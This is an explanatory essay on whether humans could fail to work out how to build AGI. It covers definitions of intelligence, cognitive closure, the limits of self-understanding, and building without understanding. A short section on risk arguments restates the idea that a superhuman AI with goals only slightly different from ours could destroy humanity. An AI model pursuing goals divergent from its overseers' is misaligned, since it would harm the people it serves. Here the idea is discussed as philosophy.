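# Could humanity fail to work out how to build artificial general intelligence?

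## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do, including learning new kinds of it. Many writers on the dangers of AI assume that somebody will eventually build AGI, and argue about how soon and what would happen next. There are two reasons to doubt this assumption. People may not be clever enough to work out how to build AGI, much as chimpanzees are not clever enough to work out how to build a radio. And the small technical improvements that laboratories make each month may never add up to AGI, however long they continue. Either could be true even if the laws of physics allow AGI and people never stop trying to build it.

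### What counts as AGI

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades earlier that collected more than seventy. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over what standard a machine must meet. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses an economic standard. Its charter, quoted in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026), describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Expert surveys have often used occupations instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the usual wording as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

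In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the psychology of intelligence testing, they divide this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and AGI requires 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% overall and zero on storing new long-term memories. A machine with that kind of gap might still do a large share of paid work, so it could come close to meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI while falling well short of this one.

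Commercial interest widens the range of definitions. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each circulate a working definition fitted to their own plans. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term also conflates how wide a system's abilities are with how good it is at each. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow set of tasks, while the first language models could be applied to almost anything but were barely articulate.

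Some authors object to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn anything learnable, and concludes that humans do not qualify. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun to illustrate that human learning depends on information reaching the brain in a form it is ready for. If a surgeon cut an infant's optic nerve and reconnected its million fibres in a random order, the same information would reach the brain, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do.

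Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that any one-sentence definition leaves out too much to be true or false. "Can solve any problem" is the clearest failure, since it takes in problems that no algorithm can solve in every case, such as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever finish running. Majumdar's alternative is to make generality relative to a stated set of tasks. For a machine A, it is the average score

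G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)]

where τ is a task drawn at random from a specified distribution, Π is the measure of performance, and B is a budget of computation, memory, time and data. Change the tasks or the budget and the same machine may no longer qualify.

A careless definition of AGI can settle whether humanity will fail before anyone has argued about it. If AGI has to solve every problem, failure is certain, however ingenious people are. If breadth alone is enough, AGI has existed for years, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser. The question is open only if AGI means a machine with roughly the range and competence of people, running on resources that people can muster. Using people as the standard also helps because human brains are evidence that this level of ability is possible, but not that anything beyond it is.

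### How a neural network learns

Most recent progress in AI has come from neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic. The program takes in numbers representing a picture or a piece of text, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to each sum. It repeats this through many layers to produce an output. Large networks have many billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

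Training sets them. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. For each batch of examples the program compares the network's output with the correct one and computes a single number, the loss, which measures the size of the error. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program moves each weight slightly that way:

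w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is a small step size. After very many of these steps, the network performs well on its training examples and, ideally, on new ones too.

A large language model is a neural network that has been trained this way on very large amounts of text, then trained further to answer, reason and act. In the first stage, the network learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word). If it gives probability p to the word that actually comes next, the loss is −ln p, which is 2.30 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Learning grammar reduces the loss, but further reductions require knowledge of what the text is about. To give a high probability to the right word after "the capital of Mongolia is", the network must somehow encode a fact of geography in its weights, and it must do the same for the arithmetic,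 chemistry and gossip that appear in the text. Developers then continue the training on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Later models can write long chains of reasoning, operate a web browser, and write and run code.

Engineers choose the shape of the network, the data and the measure of error. They do not write the method the finished network uses to solve a problem, and often they cannot say what that method is.

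By late 2026 AI systems had achieved impressive results. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. In unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Researchers still dispute whether systems like these already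 count as AGI.

### Four claims that people confuse

"AGI will never happen" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

Humanity could fail to build AGI because it is impossible in principle. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof that human minds surpass any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that no computer could emulate human thought, and the philosopher John Searle has argued that a program could imitate a person perfectly without having a mind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, answers them briefly. Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so an artificial system could use the same physics, whether or not we would call it a computer. Searle's objection is about inner understanding and does not rule out a machine that does everything a person does. Such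 a machine would be impossible only if something like a nonphysical mind acted on the brain and nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence for a version that strong. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

Or it can mean that AGI is possible, in that some arrangement of matter would produce it, but people cannot find that arrangement, even with all their instruments and institutions.

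A different claim is that people could build AGI, but not with their current approach. Systems might get better every year at the things they already do without getting closer to AGI. Alone, this claim is a reason to expect only a delay, because people who discover that their approach is wrong can try another. It is a reason to expect permanent failure only if something keeps them from switching, or if every approach available to them would also fail.

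Finally, people could be able to build AGI but never do it. It might cost too much, governments might ban it permanently, or a war might destroy the industry that makes the chips. Chalmers calls these "defeaters" and sets them aside. He concludes only that human-level AI will come, probably within centuries, if no disaster, disinclination or active prevention stops it. He admits that the line between lacking the ability and not using it is blurred. If AGI turned out to need more electricity than the world could ever generate, one could say either that people had the ability but lacked the means, or that they never had the ability.

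Someone who already accepts that AGI is physically possible and that people will keep trying to build it can set aside the first and last of these claims. The serious difficulties are whether humans are capable of working it out and whether current research is heading in the right direction. Impossibility in principle matters here only where an argument about human limits draws on it.

### The argument from continued progress

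In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris gives a popular version of the case that AGI will come. He asks the audience to picture two doors. Behind one, progress in building intelligent machines stops for good, which he thinks would take something on the scale of a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Behind the other, progress continues, and machines eventually become smarter than we are. He says the speed doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone."

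With its unstated step written in, the argument from continued progress runs as follows:

1. Human brains are physical systems and they are generally intelligent, so a physical system can be generally intelligent.
2. AI is improving, and people have strong reasons to go on improving it.
3. Nothing short of a catastrophe will stop the improvement.
4. If AI goes on improving for long enough, it will become AGI.

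Therefore, unless a catastrophe intervenes, AI will become AGI.

The opening premise is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it. Hardly anyone in this debate rejects it, apart from those who think AGI is impossible in principle. Some authors infer much more from the brain than mere possibility. *Why AGI is closer than you think*, an essay from the American think tank FAI, stresses that evolution arrived at general intelligence by blind trial and error. Chalmers argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

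But Chalmers lists ways to resist that further step. Evolution may have needed a great deal of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce. The brain shows that at least one workable design exists, but it is much weaker evidence that people can find that design or another one, because evolution produced it over billions of years and across a planet full of organisms. Chalmers still thinks the argument makes a reasonable first case for its conclusion. That seems fair, because the argument shifts the burden of proof onto doubters without settling the matter.

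People may not keep working on AI just because it is so valuable, since cost or political choice could stop them, but those doubts belong with the separate claim that people could build AGI and never do. The idea that only a catastrophe could halt improvement is more open to doubt than Harris allows. His list of things that might stop progress contains disasters and a joke about Justin Bieber becoming president, but omits the possibility that researchers run out of ideas they are capable of having. Philosophers use the term cognitive closure for cases where a mind's own make-up prevents it from ever grasping some truth or theory. If human minds are closed to the theory of intelligence, and building AGI requires that theory, improvement could stop even in a peaceful and prosperous world with well-funded laboratories.

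The unstated step, that enough improvement must end in AGI, faces the most varied objections. Improvement can continue forever and still stay below a ceiling. A design can reach a local peak, where no small change improves it even though a better design exists elsewhere. General intelligence might also require a sudden jump that no series of small steps can achieve. Some computer scientists have argued on mathematical grounds that the search for AGI is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow too fast for any realistic computer. If they are right, the search could take longer than the universe will last.

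Defenders have two replies that do not depend on human brilliance. Trained networks already do things their makers could not have programmed, so building AGI may not require a theory of intelligence. Machines might also take over the search for a method and find one that people cannot.

### Where the premise stands in arguments about risk

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe usually include the arrival of AGI as an early premise. Chalmers states the basic argument in three premises: there will be human-level AI; if there is, there will be AI above the human level; and if that happens, there will be AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. The later steps rely on the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. Harris argues that once machines are that much more competent than we are, even a slight divergence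 between their goals and ours could destroy us.

The rest of the argument depends on its opening premise. Harris treats that premise as close to certain, saying of building such a machine that "we'll inevitably do that." He dismisses the objection that it is fifty or a hundred years away, on the grounds that a date in the future is still a date. That is a good answer to someone who expects AGI late, but it doesn't address someone who suspects that AGI will never come.

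AI could be dangerous even if the premise is false. Yampolskiy observes that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it is better than people in a few strategic domains. Chalmers notes that a system well below the human level could in principle start the process of self-improvement if it were good enough at designing its own successors.

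## Whether the design of intelligence could lie beyond human minds

No amount of time or effort would give a chimpanzee the ideas it needs to build a radio. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether some parts of the world are similarly beyond human understanding, although most of them have focused on consciousness rather than intelligence.

### What it means for a mind to be closed

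The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the usual definition of cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P, or to a theory T, if and only if M's ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of P (or an understanding of T)." Closure therefore depends on both the kind of mind and the subject. A rat's mind may be closed to something that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's mind to something that people can. A property can exist even if a mind is closed to it, just as the invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the visible ones.

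McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary creature whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds worked. The creature could never form the concept of an atom or follow any explanation that relied on atoms. It might still notice that ice melts and iron rusts, and wonder why. McGinn expects it would feel permanently puzzled by the physical world, because it could never grasp the science that explains such changes.

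The linguist Noam Chomsky had already drawn a similar line, dividing unanswered questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. The mechanism of heredity was a problem in this sense even before anyone understood DNA, because people turned out to be able to solve it. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, points out that this distinction closely follows Chomsky's theory of language. Chomsky thinks children are born with a language faculty that suits only some of the logically possible grammars. He supposes that people likewise have an inborn "science-forming faculty" that gives them access to only some of the possible theories of the world.

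*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets three conditions for a permanent gap in human knowledge to count as closure. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind, not in the world. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't qualify, because any other kind of mind in our place would have the same trouble. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, so a lack of time, interest or resources doesn't count. Third, it must be complete, meaning the mind can't produce the true theory at all. By this standard, researchers who gave up on AGI because it had become too expensive would not have shown that it was closed to them.

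### The argument from animals

The main reason for thinking that people are closed to anything is a comparison with other species:

1. Every evolved mind has a particular structure, which lets it form some ideas and prevents it from forming others.
2. Because of their structure, rats and monkeys can never grasp some truths, such as truths about electrons.
3. Human minds evolved too, and they also have a particular structure.

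Therefore, there are probably some truths that human minds can never grasp.

This applies to AGI only if the knowledge people would need to build it is among those truths. The comparison with animals gives no reason to think it is.

The theory of evolution gives the comparison some support. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) summarizes an argument by the psychologist Steven Pinker. He argues that natural selection favours economical solutions to local problems, and that our ancestors could raise children without understanding the universe, so brains capable of understanding it would have been wasteful. In a later essay, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn similarly argues that a brain that could know everything is possible but would require too many resources. But he accepts that one has to consider case by case which subjects human abilities reach, because abilities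 that evolved for one purpose turn out to serve others, and people know many things that never helped anyone survive. Our ancestors had no need for prime numbers, for example, yet we understand them. Evolution therefore gives us reason to expect gaps in human understanding, but does little to show where they are.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor has a more general argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Any mind must have some built-in structure, since things without structure, such as bricks, don't learn or believe anything. That structure restricts which beliefs the mind can have, so Fodor concludes that there must be some true and important beliefs it can't have. Vlerick grants that structure restricts the ways in which a mind can represent the world, but denies that any part of the world must therefore go unrepresented. Alien scientists might have theories that no human could follow, but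 humans might still describe the same things in theories of their own. Similarly, a bat can find a moth by its echo and a person can find it by sight, even though neither can use the other's method.

Even defenders of the comparison with animals claim little for it. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, likens it to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they have moons and receive light from the sun. Such an argument can make a possibility worth taking seriously, but it can't show that any particular planet has life or that any particular subject is beyond human understanding.

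### Understanding a question and understanding its answer

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel think the comparison fails because people have language, which lets them ask about anything. A monkey that can't understand electrons can't ask about them either. Kriegel holds that understanding a question requires understanding its possible answers, so nobody could formulate a problem whose solution they couldn't understand. Dennett imagines a library that contains every possible book. If the puzzle of consciousness has a solution, one of the books is the best statement of it in fewer than 500 pages of short English sentences. He suggests that a reader who can understand every sentence in a book should be able to understand the book.

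Demircioglu replies that animals are closed to things in two ways. In what he calls linguistic closure, an animal can't grasp something because it can't understand questions about it. In non-linguistic closure, the ability to understand questions is irrelevant. Language may protect people from the first kind but not the second, so the comparison with animals still works for the second. A possible human example is what it is like to be a bat that perceives by echo. Philosophers who think that people can never know this still think that people understand the question. Demircioglu also observes that people can ask about something while knowing very little about it. Someone who has merely heard that physicists talk about "space-time" can ask what it is.

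This seems enough to defeat Kriegel's claim. A ten-year-old can ask why Fermat's Last Theorem is true but would understand hardly any of the proof, so being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. The example doesn't show that some answers can never be understood, since the child may learn the mathematics later.

Dennett's library has a special relevance to AGI, because a computer program is a text. If any program would amount to AGI, the complete program is somewhere in the library. Its design can't be impossible to put into symbols, as a bat's experience may be. But somebody still has to find the right book. With 100 different characters to choose from, the number of possible texts a million characters long is

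100^1,000,000 = 10^2,000,000

while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Nobody could find the program by reading at random. People would need some idea of what to look for, and the existence of the book doesn't show that they can have one.

### Deutsch on people as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch draws a much stronger conclusion than Dennett. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle explain anything that has an explanation.

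Deutsch's argument starts from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal computer, a simple machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough memory and time. If aliens had thoughts that no human could have, a universal computer could still simulate their brains, provided those brains obey the laws of physics. So could a person with a pencil and enough paper and time. Deutsch infers that minds capable of explanation can differ only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by building computers. He regards the idea that some truths have explanations humans could never reach as no better than belief in the supernatural. In his view, the limits of monkeys' minds are no guide to ours, because monkeys never made the jump to universality that people did.

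Boudry and colleagues use the same idea more cautiously. They suggest that other animals may be unable to understand some things, much as an adding machine can do only a few operations. Human thought and culture may be more like a universal computer, which people can extend indefinitely.

The weak point is the step from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A clerk could work through an alien's thoughts by hand without any idea of what the alien was thinking. Deutsch can answer that people do more than follow programs, because they also invent explanations, criticize them and invent better ones, with no limit on which explanations they can invent. But Turing's result doesn't establish that there is no such limit. That is a further conjecture, supported mainly by how much people have explained so far.

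Universality also leaves open who will write the program. A twenty-year-old laptop could run most of the software written since, given enough memory and time, but owning one didn't help anyone write that software sooner. Deutsch himself thinks AGI needs a breakthrough in philosophy, an account of how minds create new explanations, and he wrote in 2012 that nobody had one. In his view, people might fail to build AGI because they stop looking or look in the wrong place, but not because they are incapable of finding the answer.

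### Theories that nobody can picture

Boudry and colleagues argue that philosophers who believe some mysteries are beyond human understanding conflate several different limits. Representational closure means that a mind can't develop an accurate theory of something, even with help. Imaginative closure means that a mind has an accurate theory but can't grasp it intuitively.

Their simplest example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but mathematicians can work out whatever they want to know about it. A cube of n dimensions has

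2^(n−k) × n! / (k!(n−k)!)

parts of dimension k. For an ordinary cube, where n is 3, this gives 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, as anyone can check by looking at a die. For a tesseract it gives 16 corners, 32 edges, 24 square faces and 8 cubes. The theory is complete and exact even if the mental picture never comes.

Quantum mechanics is a harder test, because it concerns the real world and its experts admit that it baffles them. The physicist Richard Feynman remarked that "nobody understands quantum mechanics." The theory gives each possible outcome an amplitude, which can be negative or complex, and the squared size of the amplitude is the outcome's probability. If a particle can reach a detector by two routes with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2, either route alone gives a probability of 1/4, but when both are open the amplitudes cancel and the particle never arrives. Nothing in everyday life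 behaves like this. Physicists can also do the same calculations with different mathematical objects, and they don't try to agree on which gives the true picture. The theory's predictions are nevertheless extremely accurate.

Boudry and colleagues use this example to pose a dilemma for McGinn. If he says that people are closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with an excellent scientific theory and is much less worrying than it sounds. If he says that they are not, then bewilderment is weak evidence of closure, and it is most of the evidence he offers. Vlerick and Boudry trace the mistake to the word "understanding", which can mean having a true theory or feeling that one has grasped it. McGinn describes how bewildered people feel when they think about consciousness, and concludes that they can never have the true theory. He overlooks the possibility that they could have the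 theory and still feel bewildered.

The distinction matters for AGI because only representational closure, where human minds cannot represent the correct theory at all, could stop engineers from building it. Engineers with an accurate theory of intelligence could build from it even if no one found it intuitive, as electronics engineers already do with quantum mechanics.

### Brains with tools and colleagues

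Arguments about human limits usually concern a single, unaided brain. Boudry and colleagues point out that science hardly ever works that way. Instruments turn X-rays and gravitational waves into something people can see. Writing extends memory, mathematics lets people reason where intuition fails, and computers run climate models that no one could work through alone. Probably no individual understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that took thousands of physicists to detect, but together those physicists understand it.

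They imagine alien anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors notice that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds in weak gravity, and predict that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum states. The visitors would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since then. People can easily make the same mistake whenever they infer a limit from the brain alone, especially if machines count as an extension of human thought.

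Boudry and colleagues also separate hard limits, which can't be passed, from soft limits, where each step takes more effort than the last but no particular step is impossible. Judging from the history of science, they think that any limits people meet will be soft.

They mean this as reassurance, and it may reassure anyone who worries about eternal mysteries, but it is less comforting for AGI. If each advance needed twice the effort of the one before, the thirtieth advance from now would take about a billion times as much effort as the latest one (2^30 is roughly 1.07 billion). Research would stop before then, even though no truth was closed to human minds. An argument can therefore refute cognitive closure without ruling out a permanent failure to work out how to build AGI.

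### From consciousness to intelligence

McGinn's arguments are about consciousness. He is certain that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but argues that people can't find out what that property is. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how those experiences depend on neurons, and he thinks that studying the brain can never lead them from neurons to experience. He adds that a full theory would have to explain the experiences of bats, and that understanding that part would require concepts humans can't form.

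None of this applies to intelligence in the sense that matters for AGI. Whether a machine can do the intellectual work that people do is a question about its performance, which anyone can investigate by giving it a task. This doesn't require knowing what it is like to be the machine.

A later argument of McGinn's gives some reason to think that people could understand the design of intelligence. According to Vlerick's summary, McGinn conjectures that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that combine according to laws, as in physics, grammar and geometry, and that consciousness can't be understood this way. But a computer program consists of simple instructions that combine according to exact rules. If some program can be generally intelligent, then at least one generally intelligent system can be completely described in the form McGinn thinks suits human minds. The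 description might be far too long for anyone to take in, but tools and colleagues can help with that.

McGinn's position would imply that humanity will fail to build AGI only if building it requires a theory of intelligence and such a theory is out of reach even for large groups of people with computers. The first condition is doubtful, since people often make things they don't understand. Whether the second holds depends largely on what intelligence is like.

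*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) describes two views of intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that human-level AI would need a few discoveries like those of Einstein and Maxwell, followed by a modest engineering project. On this view, a compact theory of intelligence exists. Others see the mind as a collection of special tricks that evolution added one at a time. In that case, looking for a general theory would be like looking for a formula that generates the second half of a phone book from the first.

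Salamon and colleagues find modest support for the compact theory. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that adding more of the same structure helps. Complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, so it can't be very hard to evolve from a simple nervous system. Programmers can also write a learning method that is optimal for every kind of data in fewer than 100 lines of code, although it would need infinite computing power. However, nervous systems themselves may have required extraordinary luck to evolve. Any learning method that does well on some data must also do worse on other data, so people may succeed more because they are adapted to their surroundings than because they have a general ability.

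The networks behind recent AI don't fit either picture neatly. Their training method can be described in a few pages, but it produces billions of weights that nobody can read. Even if intelligence is like a Swiss army knife, a collection of many separate tricks, it doesn't follow that its design is beyond human minds. Salamon and colleagues expect that AI would then develop gradually, as researchers accumulated one trick after another. Since people can discover tricks one by one, failure would more likely come from there being too many to find than from any one being impossible for humans to conceive.

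### Fodor on general reasoning

Fodor had a separate reason for pessimism that does concern intelligence. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he divided the mind into specialized systems, such as those for seeing and for parsing sentences, and a central system that decides what to believe. The specialized systems draw on a limited stock of information, so scientists can study them one at a time. In the central system, by contrast, any fact may turn out to be relevant to any other, as when a botanist's observation settles a question in astronomy. How well a belief fits also depends on features of the person's beliefs as a whole, such as their simplicity. Fodor proposed, half in jest, a law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

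Even if Fodor was right, his argument would show only that general reasoning can't be explained as the step-by-step manipulation of symbols, where each step depends on the symbols immediately involved. He gave no proof that every other explanation would fail too. His evidence was that nobody had made progress, but people could have said the same about heredity in 1850, and scientists later explained it.

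Building AGI may not require the explanation that Fodor despaired of finding, of how minds select what is relevant. It requires a machine that can use the relevant facts, wherever they come from. Large language models already do this to a considerable extent, drawing on chemistry, law and gossip in a single answer, although nobody has a satisfactory theory of how they select what is relevant. They may fall short of general reasoning in other ways, but Fodor's argument gives no reason to think that people need such a theory before they can build the machine.

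### Hayek on brains explaining brains

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave an argument closer to a proof in *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on psychology. He argued that explaining things means classifying them, and that anything that classifies must have a more complex structure than the things it classifies. He concluded that a brain can never fully explain itself or another brain of equal complexity. This is plausible because a brain would need at least N distinguishable states to represent a system with N possible states in full detail, and more to do anything else at the same time.

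Hayek's conclusion is about explaining a brain in full detail. He thought people could still explain the principle on which brains work. Meteorologists, for example, understand how hurricanes form without tracking every molecule of air. The argument also applies only to a brain that has to hold the whole explanation within itself, not to one that can store parts of it on paper or in a computer.

Building AGI requires understanding the principle by which it works, but not every detail. The human genome, for example, has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte of memory, so it can't individually specify the roughly hundred trillion connections between neurons in an adult brain. It specifies a system that grows and then learns, with much help from the cell and the surroundings. A designer who knew how to specify such a system would not need to know what every connection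 did. Hayek himself thought it logically possible that people who knew the principle could build a machine that reproduced the workings of the brain and explained what they could not explain unaided.

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949 that a machine can make something more complex than itself. Some people have the cruder worry that this is impossible, because a machine that makes another seems to need a full plan of its product as well as the tools to build it, which would make it the more complex of the two. Von Neumann described a machine with three parts: a builder that constructs whatever a set of instructions specifies, a copier that duplicates the instructions, and a controller that runs the builder and copier in turn and places the copied instructions in the new machine. If the instructions describe these three parts, the machine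 makes a replica of itself. If they also describe an additional device, the offspring can do everything its parent can and has the device as well. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a threshold of complexity can make only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make things more complex.

Von Neumann's construction shows that a machine can make something more complex than itself, but it doesn't explain where the instructions for the additional device come from. In evolution they come from random changes that selection keeps or discards, while in engineering someone or something has to find them. His result therefore removes one supposed barrier to AGI without showing that people can find the design.

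### Charlesworth's theorem

*The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth, contains the most exact result about self-understanding. The paper considers halting problems, where the task is to determine whether a given program will ever finish running. These problems test reasoning broadly, because many mathematical conjectures amount to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample will never stop.

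The theorem applies to any agent A, which may be a person, a team or a machine, and any program S that tries to answer halting problems. A has complete deductive knowledge of S's reliability if, for every halting problem, A can prove whether S answers it wrongly and can prove what S answers if it answers at all. According to the theorem, if A has this knowledge, A can prove that S lacks A's own ability, because there is a halting problem that A settles correctly and S does not.

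The proof builds a troublesome program out of S. Call it S′. It asks S whether S′ will halt, and then does the opposite:

- If S answers that S′ halts, S′ runs forever.
- If S answers that S′ runs forever, S′ halts.
- If S never answers, S′ goes on waiting and so never halts.

S does not give the right answer in any of these cases. But A can prove which wrong answer S gives, or that S gives no answer, and can work out from that what S′ really does.

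Suppose that S were an exact copy of A's own way of answering such problems. A would get S′ right and S would not, so S would not be an exact copy. Therefore, no agent can have complete deductive knowledge of an exact copy of itself. This holds however many mistakes the agent makes about other programs, which is an improvement on earlier arguments from Gödel's theorem that have to assume people never contradict themselves.

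Charlesworth turns this into a limit on understanding by using the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that people don't really understand something until they can teach it to a computer. If fully understanding a mind requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it, then no mind can fully understand itself. Charlesworth takes no position on whether Knuth was right. A related theorem in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) covers groups. If a program could exactly simulate the combined thinking of a set of people, there would be a particular truth about that program that those people, working together, could not correctly state.

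These theorems are only a small obstacle to AGI. They concern exact copies, and AGI doesn't have to be an exact copy of anyone. They restrict what a mind can know about itself, so they don't prevent a thousand researchers from understanding a machine that thinks as well as one of them. They also rule out only knowledge far beyond what engineering requires, since companies release large programs every day without being able to prove what those programs will do on every input. Charlesworth says that his theorem doesn't show human-level AI to be impossible. He also notes, in the 2019 paper, that people who write programs that learn from data don't meet Knuth's standard of understanding, and often write them because they don't know how to do the task themselves.

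### Telling a closed problem from an unsolved one

People can tell that monkeys are unable to understand the theory of electrons because people have the theory. Nobody can observe our limits in the same way, so we would have to detect them ourselves, and a problem we could never solve might look to us just like a difficult one.

A long record of failure is weak evidence that a problem is beyond human minds. McGinn himself calls it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive." Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for 358 years before Andrew Wiles proved it. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was still unsolved when Charlesworth cited it in 2019, but Levent Alpöge produced a computer-checked proof with Claude in November 2026. Whether that shows the problem was within human reach depends on whether machines count among the tools people may use. We still don't know whether unaided human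 minds could have proved it.

An impossibility proof would be better evidence, but it would have to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in a book that no one can model the human nervous system well enough to produce AGI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and don't rule out another kind of theory. Boudry and colleagues similarly object that McGinn would have to show that no possible combination of tools and colleagues could ever help. They add that he would need to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that human minds aren't suited to understanding it, and the more he knew, the less closed the subject would be. It is fair to demand such proof of someone who asserts that a subject is closed to human minds, but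 the claim that it might be closed requires less.

The remaining evidence is indirect. If a subject were closed to humans in the way that electrons are closed to monkeys, one would not expect people to have useful partial theories, smaller questions they could answer, or any benefit from better instruments. Research on intelligence has had all three. Psychologists can measure mental abilities, and engineers have predicted how much a larger network would improve before building it. This makes intelligence look more like a difficult problem than a mystery, but progress of this kind might also be possible in a closed subject. McGinn's imaginary creature, which can think only about what it perceives, might chart the tides and predict eclipses more accurately every century without ever arriving at the idea of an atom.

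## Building something without understanding it

McGinn's imaginary creature could never form the idea of an atom, but it could still learn to make bronze. People smelted metal for thousands of years before anyone had a correct theory of what happened in the furnace. Craft traditions, natural selection and the training of neural networks all seem to count against the premise that people must understand intelligence before they can build it, as would a software copy of a human brain.

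### Wheels and bows

Anthropologists disagree about how people without modern science came to make well-designed things like bows and kayaks. Some think the makers reasoned about cause and effect. Others think each generation copied the best designs it saw and kept small changes that happened to help, usually without knowing why they helped.

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* on whether people can improve a device without understanding it. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a weight that slid along each spoke. The students had to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Two things determine its speed. The wheel spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is off to one side, towards the top and the downhill edge.

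Each student had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their results to the next student in a chain of five. After the tries, each student also took a test of understanding, predicting which wheel was faster in each of ten pairs. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final try rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, close to the maximum of about 154. The average test score did not improve, going from 4.60 in the first generation to 4.47 in the fifth.

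In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for their successor. This didn't make the wheels improve faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors, while 18 received one that was irrelevant. Those who inherited a theory covering one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

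There is similar evidence from outside the laboratory. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses a study of bow makers among the Hadza, a foraging people of Tanzania, and concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. But in the experiment reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), participants improved a physical system over several generations, and their understanding improved along with it. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin also objects that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the students in the wheel experiment avoided settings that were obviously bad.

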